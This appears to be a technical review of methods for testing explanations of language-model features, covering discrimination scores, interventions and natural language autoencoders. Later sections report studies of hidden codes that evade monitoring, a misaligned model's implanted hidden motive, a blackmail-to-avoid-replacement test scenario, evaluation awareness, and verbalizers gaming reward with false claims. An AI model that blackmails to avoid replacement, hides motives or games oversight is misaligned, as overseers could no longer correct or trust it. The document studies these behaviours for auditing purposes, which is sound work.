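Suppose feature f responds to plural nouns in algebra and feature g to plural nouns in science. One pair of texts might be "Both equations have integer roots" for f and "The cells divide every hour" for g. Given the label "plural nouns" for f, the judge might score them 0.93 and 0.95, and over many pairs it would score f's text higher only about half the time. Given "plural nouns in algebra", it might score them 0.95 and 0.10, and it would nearly always score f's text higher.

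Two features with the same label can't both do well against each other. When the judge prefers f's text, f succeeds and g fails, so their scores add up to at most 1. The sum can be lower because the formula counts a tie as a failure for both. A judge that answered only yes or no would produce ties on most pairs and give "plural nouns" a score near 0, so ties should count as half.

Suppose five of the eight rivals are also plural-noun features and three are unrelated. The label "plural nouns" would then score (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 1)/8 ≈ 0.69. McCann suggests four pairs for each rival, or 32 in all. With so few pairs, a label no better than chance would score above 0.6 about 11% of the time, if the pairs are independent. Using more pairs would be practical, because 32 pairs need only 64 judgements, fewer than the 200 texts per feature in Paulo and colleagues' detection test. McCann's estimate that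 discrimination takes about 32 times as much work as detection therefore seems too high.

A more basic problem is that the score needs texts on which each feature is active without the other. If g responds to all plural nouns and f only to those in algebra, f is never active without g, so there is no t⁺ to draw. Yet a good label should distinguish a specific feature from a more general one. Near-duplicate features cause a similar problem because they differ on only a few texts, perhaps where one activation fell just below the cut-off, and even an accurate label might not predict those differences.

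McCann did not compute the score. The closest evidence is Delisle and Tan's test, which also draws its negatives from texts that activate a similar feature but counts any text that activates f as a positive. This rule for positives removes the problem with specific and general features when f is the specific one. Their average of 0.68 suggests that machine-written explanations separate features from their neighbours, though not well. The figure is only a rough guide to what discrimination scores would be, because Delisle and Tan chose rivals with similar directions, while McCann's would be chosen for similar activations.

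### When a shared label is good enough

Whether a shared label is a mistake depends on how the reader uses it. Someone browsing a dictionary for features related to grammar is barely hindered if twenty of them are labelled "plural nouns". The label is also a fair summary when features in successive layers are active on nearly the same texts, or when the claim is about the group, for example that the model represents grammatical number in many places.

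A label shared by several features is an error when someone relies on it to identify one of them. If a researcher reports that a model "uses a plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, readers cannot tell which of the 101 plural-noun features it was, and another researcher who tests a different one might get a different result. A label is also an error when it covers texts on which the feature does not activate, regardless of how many features share it. A short heading followed by what distinguishes the feature, such as "plural nouns, in algebra", would give readers both the general subject and a way to identify the feature.

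If two features respond to the same inputs but affect the output differently, neither hard negatives nor the discrimination score will show it.

### Padding the label and picking the rivals

McCann also offers a correction that takes less compute. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is very easy to game, because adding any word that makes the label unique removes the penalty. It can also rank labels wrongly when nobody is gaming it. For example, a label that scores 0.95 but is shared by two features drops to 0.475, below a unique label that does no better than chance.

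The discrimination score is harder to inflate with extra words, since they have to help the judge. But they can help because of a quirk in the sample. If the algebra texts all came from school textbooks, adding "in school textbooks" would separate them from the science texts even if the feature didn't depend on the source. In *SAEExplainer*, the label that replaced "web development instructions" named the Dart programming language and two specific items in Dart code, `package:flutter` and `Zone`. Texts written from the new label activated the feature strongly, but testing whether the feature needs those items would require Dart code without them. A tester can also delete one detail at a time and score the label again on fresh texts, keeping only the details that improve the score. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for length, although they think shorter explanations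 are generally more useful.

The choice of rivals can affect the score even more. Eight rivals drawn at random from McCann's collection would include only about one other "plural nouns" feature, and the label "plural nouns" would score about 0.93 on average. If the eight closest rivals were all "plural nouns" features, the label would score about 0.5. McCann expects different reasonable ways of choosing rivals to rank labels similarly, but has not checked. Even a fixed rule could select different rivals, because the available features depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan found that only 44% to 68% of an SAE's features had a close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. Choosing the rivals before writing the explanation, and reporting the score against the closest rival as well as the average, would make a favourable choice of rivals easier to spot.

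Hard negatives can also give away the answer, as Chen found with the marks in fuzzing tests. If the activating texts come from one source and the near misses from another, a scorer may separate them by length or style. A simple check in the discrimination test is to give the judge the rival's explanation instead. If that explanation is accurate, the judge should now choose the rival's texts. If it still chooses the original feature's texts, it is probably using something other than the explanation.

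## Interventions: testing what a feature does to the output

In an intervention, the tester changes an activation while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Ma and colleagues instead altered the input, by inserting tokens into texts. With an intervention, the tester can distinguish two features that respond to the same inputs but affect the output differently.

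### Information that is present but unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it returns x.

The explanation "equals the input" predicts both h₁ and h₃ perfectly, but only h₃ affects the output. If the input is 3, changing h₃ to 5 changes the output to 5, while changing h₁ to 5 instead leaves the output at 3. Comparing explanations with activations could not show which value the network uses.

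A feature in a language model could be active on every mention of a year and on nothing else, yet play no part when the model answers a question about dates. The explanation "mentions of years" would have perfect precision and recall, but it would still mislead anyone who switched the feature off to change those answers.

### Swapping a neuron's value between two inputs

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the information that its neurons' explanations name. Their method, the interchange intervention, takes a neuron's value from one input and inserts it while the model processes another. They illustrate it with a neuron explained as "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is":

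1. Check that the model answers correctly for every year in the test, so that a failure can't be due to the model's arithmetic.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value and let the model compute everything else as usual.
4. Compare the answer with the prediction. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should now be 2001. If it is still 2024, the prediction has failed.

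The score is the share of input pairs for which the swap produces the predicted answer.

This is a demanding test for a single neuron. If a neuron's activation is 8 on every year and 0 elsewhere, "years" describes it perfectly, and the model might use it to recognise that the answer should be a year. But the neuron has the same value for 2000 and 2023, so swapping its value between them changes nothing. The neuron could pass only if its value differed from year to year, which the explanation doesn't claim. Swapping values between a year and another word would be a fairer test of a year detector. The formal definition allows such pairs, but the experiments only used inputs from within the concept.

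Those experiments covered six concepts, with two tasks for each. The model had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is", or name the day after a given weekday. Each test used 256 pairs of inputs. Huang and colleagues ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped anything from the top 1% to the whole layer at once.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those explained as responding to numbers had more effect than random neurons, but far less than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept on the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure, or about 1,280, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

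Groups of neurons could pass the test, since those chosen by activation did, although that method had the advantage of using the test inputs. The explanations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered for these tasks. Like the audit of the same collection, this result is little evidence about current explanations of SAE features.

### Scoring the effect on generated text

A swap requires a task with a known answer, and many features have no such task. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score uses ordinary generated text instead. They found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple explanation in terms of its inputs. To explain such a feature, they amplify it on ten prompts and show the explainer which next tokens became more probable.

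To score the explanation, they have the model continue 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A second model then estimates how probable the explanation z is after each text:

S = E[log p(z | text with the intervention) − log p(z | text without it)]

The average is over prompts. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log(0.02/0.005) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

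The score depends on how strongly the researchers amplify the feature. A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same words after every prompt. Those words are easy to describe but may have little to do with the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's altered and normal next-token probabilities. A KL divergence of 0 means the intervention left the probabilities unchanged.

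SAE features scored higher than features with random directions, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Many features with poor fuzzing scores had clear effects on the output, so a low score on an activation test doesn't mean a feature has no good explanation.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares two ways of describing these effects. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token, then lists the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, and it works less well in early layers. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 short texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. An explainer then turns either list into a description. For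 the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, each method takes less than 1% of the computation required to collect top-activating texts.

A description of what activates a feature and a description of what it does to the output can both be right and still differ. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the descriptions suggest that the feature promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

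Gur-Arieh and colleagues test each description in two ways. For the input test, a model writes five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones, and the description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the fitting sentences. If the feature doesn't activate on any of the ten, the description fails, so pass rates can be far below 50%. For the output test, a judge reads three sets of generated text, one with this feature amplified and two with other randomly chosen features amplified, and picks the set that matches the description. Random guessing would give a pass rate of one third. The table gives pass rates in percent for SAEs fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward layers and to GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

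| Description based on | Llama, input | Llama, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three, one new description | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Output-based descriptions do much worse on the input test, and their advantage on the output test is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The advantage is clear for residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, where VocabProj scored 56.5% and top-activating texts scored 49.2%, but the differences between single methods in the table are within the margin of error. Combining all the evidence works best overall.

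The output test is also fairly easy, because the rival features are chosen at random. Even a vague description like "conflict" would probably be enough to distinguish the war feature's text from texts about cooking and programming. Rivals that promote similar words, or that share the feature's label, would test whether the description is specific to this feature's effect.

### Predicting effects from activations

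Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which activations correlate with it, and then intervene on those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this evidence generally can't determine what the intervention will do. In the tiny network above, h₁ correlates perfectly with the output, so a regression on h₁ predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is zero. More generally, the paper proves that if an edit moves activations in a direction in which activations on the observed texts never vary, no statistic based on those activations and outputs can establish even whether the effect is positive or negative without further assumptions about the model.

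The model's gradient measures how quickly the output changes when each activation changes slightly, so multiplying it by the planned edit predicts the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues tested such predictions on eleven kinds of task, with SAEs for four models. Among features whose removal had some effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91% to 97% of cases. Linear probes, which are regressions on activations at the last token, did so in only 17% to 35%.

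That is worse than guessing, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the four models, the gradient predicted a real effect for about 30% to 37% of the selected features where the probe predicted almost none, usually because those features were active only at earlier tokens. Such features were rare in Llama 3.1 8B, and the probe still did poorly there, though on a small sample.

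In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that one discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

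These discovery scores don't measure the quality of written explanations, but an explanation such as "makes the model say Turkish" has the same weakness if the only evidence for it is that the feature is active when the model says "Turkish".

### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can also produce the predicted effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In the tiny network, take the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. For an input of 3 the hidden values are (3, 0, 3), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Swapping only the component along v from the second run into the first gives

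(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3),

and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, exactly as if v carried the input. But h₁ never affects the output, and h₂ is always zero when the network runs normally. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from h₁ and uses it to activate h₂. Meanwhile h₃, which really carries the input, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. When a text says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary", partly by using information about the order of the names. The researchers searched the eighth feed-forward layer for a direction along which swapping activations between sentences with different name orders would push the model towards "John". They measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

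Swapping the direction they found reduced the preference by 46.7%, but swapping the entire layer shifted it slightly toward "Mary", by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that can affect the layer's output and a part that can't. Swapping the part that can't had no effect, as expected, and swapping the other part reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Most of the original effect therefore came from combining the two, as in the tiny network. Such combinations are easy to find because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer's activations have no effect on its output.

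Interventions on directions aren't always misleading. In the residual stream, the same search found a direction with an effect of 140.7%, and the effect was still 127.5% when Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that the relevant later components could use. The illusion is a particular risk when a search selects a direction because swapping it changes the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an SAE feature could in principle have the same fault, but they don't claim that features in trained SAEs generally do.

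Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. Suppose two features each signal that a subject is plural, and the model writes "are" if either is active. Switching off one feature changes nothing, so its explanation seems to fail, even though switching off both changes the verb. Makelov and colleagues also note that some normally inactive components take over when a tester removes another component. If switching off a feature has no effect, that is therefore stronger evidence that the feature isn't *necessary* than that the model doesn't use it. Testing similar features as a group can help, but the group's effect doesn't show what each feature contributes.

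### Controls

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is never perfect, and replacing the activation with the reconstruction can change the output before the tester edits any feature. The remedy is to add only the intended change to the original activation h:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where D is the decoder matrix and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. Suppose h is (5, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (4, 2), and the feature contributes (1, 0). Removing the feature from the reconstruction leaves (3, 2), which doubles the intended change. The formula gives (4, 2). An edit that changes no feature should leave the output exactly as it was, which is a quick check that the code is right.

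Any sufficiently large change may disrupt the model, so the tester should compare the feature with random directions, using edits of the same length, to see whether the direction matters. But an edit's length is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In the "Turkish" example, the longer edit had the smaller effect. Matching the edits' effect on the output, measured by KL divergence, makes it fairer to compare how well explanations describe the resulting text.

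Setting a feature to a value it takes on real inputs is safer than setting it to an arbitrary large one, but it can still create an unnatural combination of values. In the tiny network, the component along v came from a real input, yet the swap gave (4, 1, 3), which no input would produce. Splitting the direction, as Makelov and colleagues did, tests directly for such combinations.

The tester also needs to measure side effects. If amplifying a "Turkish" feature makes every language name more probable, the predicted effect is real but the explanation is too specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend choosing controls to suit the claim, and add that even a well-controlled experiment shows only what the manipulation does. The tester needs further evidence about the pathway to show that the unmodified model works the same way.

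### Choosing the strength and the prompts

A tester who can choose the strength freely can often find one at which a wrong label passes. If the judge in the three-way test is guessing, a label has a one-in-three chance of passing at each strength. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid this by fixing the strengths in advance and giving the judge the texts from all four together.

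A good pass rate also doesn't show that the steering strength was reasonable. Doubling the KL targets for 800 features gave similar results, but the text became more degenerate and less like the model's probable behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually predicted the direction of the effect up to a feature's highest observed activation. At five times that level, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Behaviour under very strong steering may therefore be weak evidence of a feature's ordinary role, and the same caution applies to steering by editing a generated explanation.

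The choice of prompts can favour a wrong label too. Suppose a feature makes the model stick to its current subject, but its label is "finance". If all the prompts are about banks, amplifying the feature produces more text about finance, and the label passes the test. Paulo and colleagues draw their prompts from texts that activate the feature, so their score could have this problem. Neutral openings such as "I think" avoid it, but may miss effects that depend on context, such as turning a business dispute into a "trade war". It would be harder for a wrong label to pass if the test used both kinds of prompt, and if the label and the amplification strength were chosen before seeing the test prompts.

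## Explanations of whole activations, tested by reconstruction

Most explanations discussed so far describe one neuron or feature across many inputs. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation vector, the model's state at one token of one text. There are no activations on other inputs to predict, so the main test is whether a second model can rebuild the vector from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

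### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector R(z) of the same size as h. Training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where every h has length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which an explanation earns more reward the smaller its error.

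Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense because they had never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start before reinforcement learning. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, and they then trained both copies on pairs of activations and summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for departing from the warm-start style helps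 keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, some explanations became garbled even as FVE rose.

### What a good reconstruction proves

A high FVE means that this reconstructor can recover much of the activation from the explanation, but the explanation can still be false. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever the text is about Lyon, and a different name whenever it is about Paris. The reconstructor trains on these explanations, so it learns to turn "Paris" into the activation for Lyon, and the error is as small as if the name were right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

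In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal warm-start summaries and one with summaries in which Claude tried to make every statement false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A language-model judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims about the text as true, and 0.7% of the second's.

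Training removes some falsehoods. When Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was always the same, it carried no information about the activation and took up space in an explanation limited to 150 tokens. The loss gives no reason to remove a false statement that varies with the input, since it can carry information about the activation.

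Much of the reconstruction may depend on a few words. Claude's deliberately false summaries still usually quoted the end of the text correctly. When Zhang and Turner kept only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the final token, FVE still reached 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B the last 12 tokens of the text without an explanation. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs. The models differ, but 0.64 falls within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported, so a verbalizer that only guessed the last dozen tokens correctly might score about as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an explanation of under 500 tokens can't repeat a longer text in full, but it may not need to repeat the full text to score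 well.

Some true information also doesn't reduce the loss. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) show that the smallest expected error for an explanation is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations compatible with it and all vectors have length 1. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. These directions average to zero, so the error is 2. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2.

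### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that a reader wouldn't notice, for instance in the order of the passages or the choice of synonyms. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the passages, paraphrased them or translated them into French before reconstruction, which would remove information carried by the exact order or wording. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Shortening the explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but it also removes content.

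*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for a released NLA built on Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording an explanation damaged the reconstruction only 2.1% as much as replacing the explanation with one from a different conversation.

These tests would miss the "Paris" code, which survives translation because it depends on what the words mean. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in small models trained on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. Dingeto changed the explanations one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. If changing a claim makes the reconstruction worse, the reconstruction depends on that claim. If the claim is also false, the two models may be using it as a code.

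All five standard training runs produced such codes. Dingeto then tested a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's explanations. Where the codes occurred, the original reconstructor depended on 53% to 89% of the claims and the new one on only 8% to 23%. The new one still depended on the true claims, so it wasn't simply worse at using explanations. Swapping the reconstructor therefore detects codes that paraphrasing can't, though the evidence that they arise comes from synthetic data, not a released NLA.

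### Checking single claims

Many claims in an explanation are about the text the model was reading, so a judge can check them. Zhang and Turner report that, for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about a named entity and 24% of claims about a specific detail. The false claims are mostly confabulations, which fit the theme but get the specifics wrong. For example, for a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

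Better reconstruction did not make false claims less common. In the Claude NLAs, false claims about the context stayed roughly as frequent throughout training, and in smaller open models they became more common. The share of true claims in Zhang and Turner's normal NLA fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported or contradicted claims increased, and that their share of the text rose by as much as 11 percentage points.

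Lek and colleagues estimated that 76% to 93% of the claims made by the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models were unsupported or contradicted. That probably overstates how many are false, because the judge saw only the text before the activation, which can't confirm a prediction about what comes next. The same explanations were still informative overall, since a second judge that read only the explanation picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

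The reconstructor might help find false claims, since a claim that doesn't match the activation should contribute little to the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show much about any single claim. Deleting a false claim that fitted the theme also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. This suggests how confabulations can earn reward, because naming the wrong Korean source still gives the reconstructor evidence that the text is about Korean history.

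Deletion removes a claim's theme along with its details. Dingeto instead replaced only the detail, in 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. However, the test misses some cases where the reconstruction does depend on the detail. In a control, a related method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2% by 28% to correct for the missed cases gives about 7%, but this correction is rough at best because the control worked differently.

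Denamganaï ran a similar comparison, in which a language model changed one claim in an explanation to make it false. The original explanation gave the closer reconstruction in 60.2% of comparisons across 35 cases, but the standard error was 6.7 points, so the difference from 50% could be chance. Compared with explanations of other conversations, the original gave the closer reconstruction all 320 times. The single-claim comparisons test sensitivity to truth only if the original claim was true. Most claims in the released Qwen NLA's explanations seem to lack support, so many of these comparisons were probably between two false claims, with no reason to expect a closer reconstruction from either. The result is good evidence that changing one claim barely affects the reconstruction, but weaker evidence about how well the reconstructor separates true claims from false ones.

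Two other checks don't use the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims which recurred across tokens were more often true. Recurrence therefore helps readers judge a claim, but the ten activations come from the same text and pass through the same verbalizer, so a systematic mistake would recur too. They also found strong agreement between explanations and the SAE features active at the same point. But features tend to be broader than the claims, so a feature for Korean history could appear to support a claim that names the wrong king.

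### Describing the input instead of the model

Even a true explanation may reveal nothing about the model if it only repeats what the input contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two earlier methods for putting activations into words. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has not been further trained for the task. The questions were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input.

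With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also got 64% when given only the input text. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to recover the input from the activations. Given only this recovered text, Llama again averaged 64%. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions by reconstructing the input and answering from its own knowledge. In a further experiment, when the verbalizer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, its answers often reflected that knowledge.

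Activation oracles, language models that take activations as input and answer any question about them, raise the same concern. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classification, and prediction of the words before or after the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle could score as well as a perfect one on many tests by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering from that text.

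A test can rule this out by asking for something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's. They recovered the word for most of the models they tried.

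Bazzani and Mossing chose questions that Qwen3-8B answers badly from the text, such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The explanations contained an inference that Qwen3-8B didn't state when asked, but the experiment can't show whether Qwen3-8B had already made that inference or the verbalizer made it.

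The same ambiguity affects a test in which an agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, in both cases without access to the training data that had implanted the motive. But the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer's weights already held the relevant knowledge. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it weakens the evidence that the motive was present in a particular activation.

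### Steering with an edited explanation

NLAs also allow a kind of intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written anything, the explanations already mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that it had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z), and added it to the activation at the line break:

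h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings. Some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the edit produces a direction that can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation described the plan correctly, because the direction might make "mouse" more likely in any context. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

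A second experiment avoids naming the answer. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gives an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded". Steering with the difference increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and didn't seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public API.

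Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest, more modestly, that the added vector acts like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and steering would have the same effect in all three cases.

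### Claims about unspoken beliefs

Often, nobody can check the claims that matter most for safety. In one simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning any suspicion of a test, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". There is no record of what the model believed to check this explanation against.

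Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They read explanations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as suspicious if a grader found awareness of being tested in any of them. They used three manipulations:

- **Tests against real use.** Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% on ordinary Claude.ai conversations.
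- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and a matched control. Adding the direction raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the awareness on all six.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. An exam question about an unknown compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several differences were within the noise.

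An NLA that mentioned tests at random would have failed these predictions. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. Rewriting a prompt to be realistic removes both the formatting and the reason for suspicion. Steering to raise awareness is also weak evidence, because it adds the idea of a test to the activation, and the verbalizer's output may just reflect that. The drop under negative steering is more informative, although it might suppress any mention of tests, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

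One way to separate the two hypotheses would be to use a prompt that keeps the exam format but clearly comes from real use, such as a student asking for help with last year's exam. Awareness should be low if the explanations track a belief about being tested, but stay high if they track the format.

The rates themselves don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If the NLA or the grader wrongly indicated suspicion in a fraction ε of explanations, and the errors were independent, the share of responses counted as suspicious would be

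1 − (1 − ε)⁵⁰.

An error rate of 0.6% would be enough to produce the 26% figure. The low figure for ordinary conversations rules out a constant error rate that high, but errors could be more common on benchmark text. The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than was explicit in the model's output, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage that expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

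Some claims about a model's reasons have checkable consequences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a specific edit to the prompt would change how often a behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes the rate by at most 15 points. Bazzani and Mossing note that NLAs did not help predict these outcomes beyond what a reader could predict from the transcript alone.

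### Rewarding accurate claims

One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy as well as reconstruction. A 2026 forum post proposed adding to the reward the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also occur in the source text. In the author's run on one model, that share rose from 12% to 42% over 800 training steps, and FVE hardly changed. Matching strings is a crude test of truth, since a correct name can appear in a false sentence.

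Bazzani and Mossing used a language-model judge instead. The judge compares each explanation with the preceding text and four sampled continuations, and scores it from 1 to 9. Training adds 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4 to the reconstruction reward, where s is the judge's score, which is enough to account for roughly half of the variation in reward. Using this added term for fifty steps at the end of training substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations made fewer of them, mainly by becoming vague, with phrases like "likely university setting".

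The judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. Only the reconstruction error therefore constrains these claims, and a claim can reduce that error without being true. The claims might still become more accurate if the verbalizer learns a general habit of stating only what the activation supports. But the reward could also train the verbalizer to confine its false statements to claims the judge can't check.

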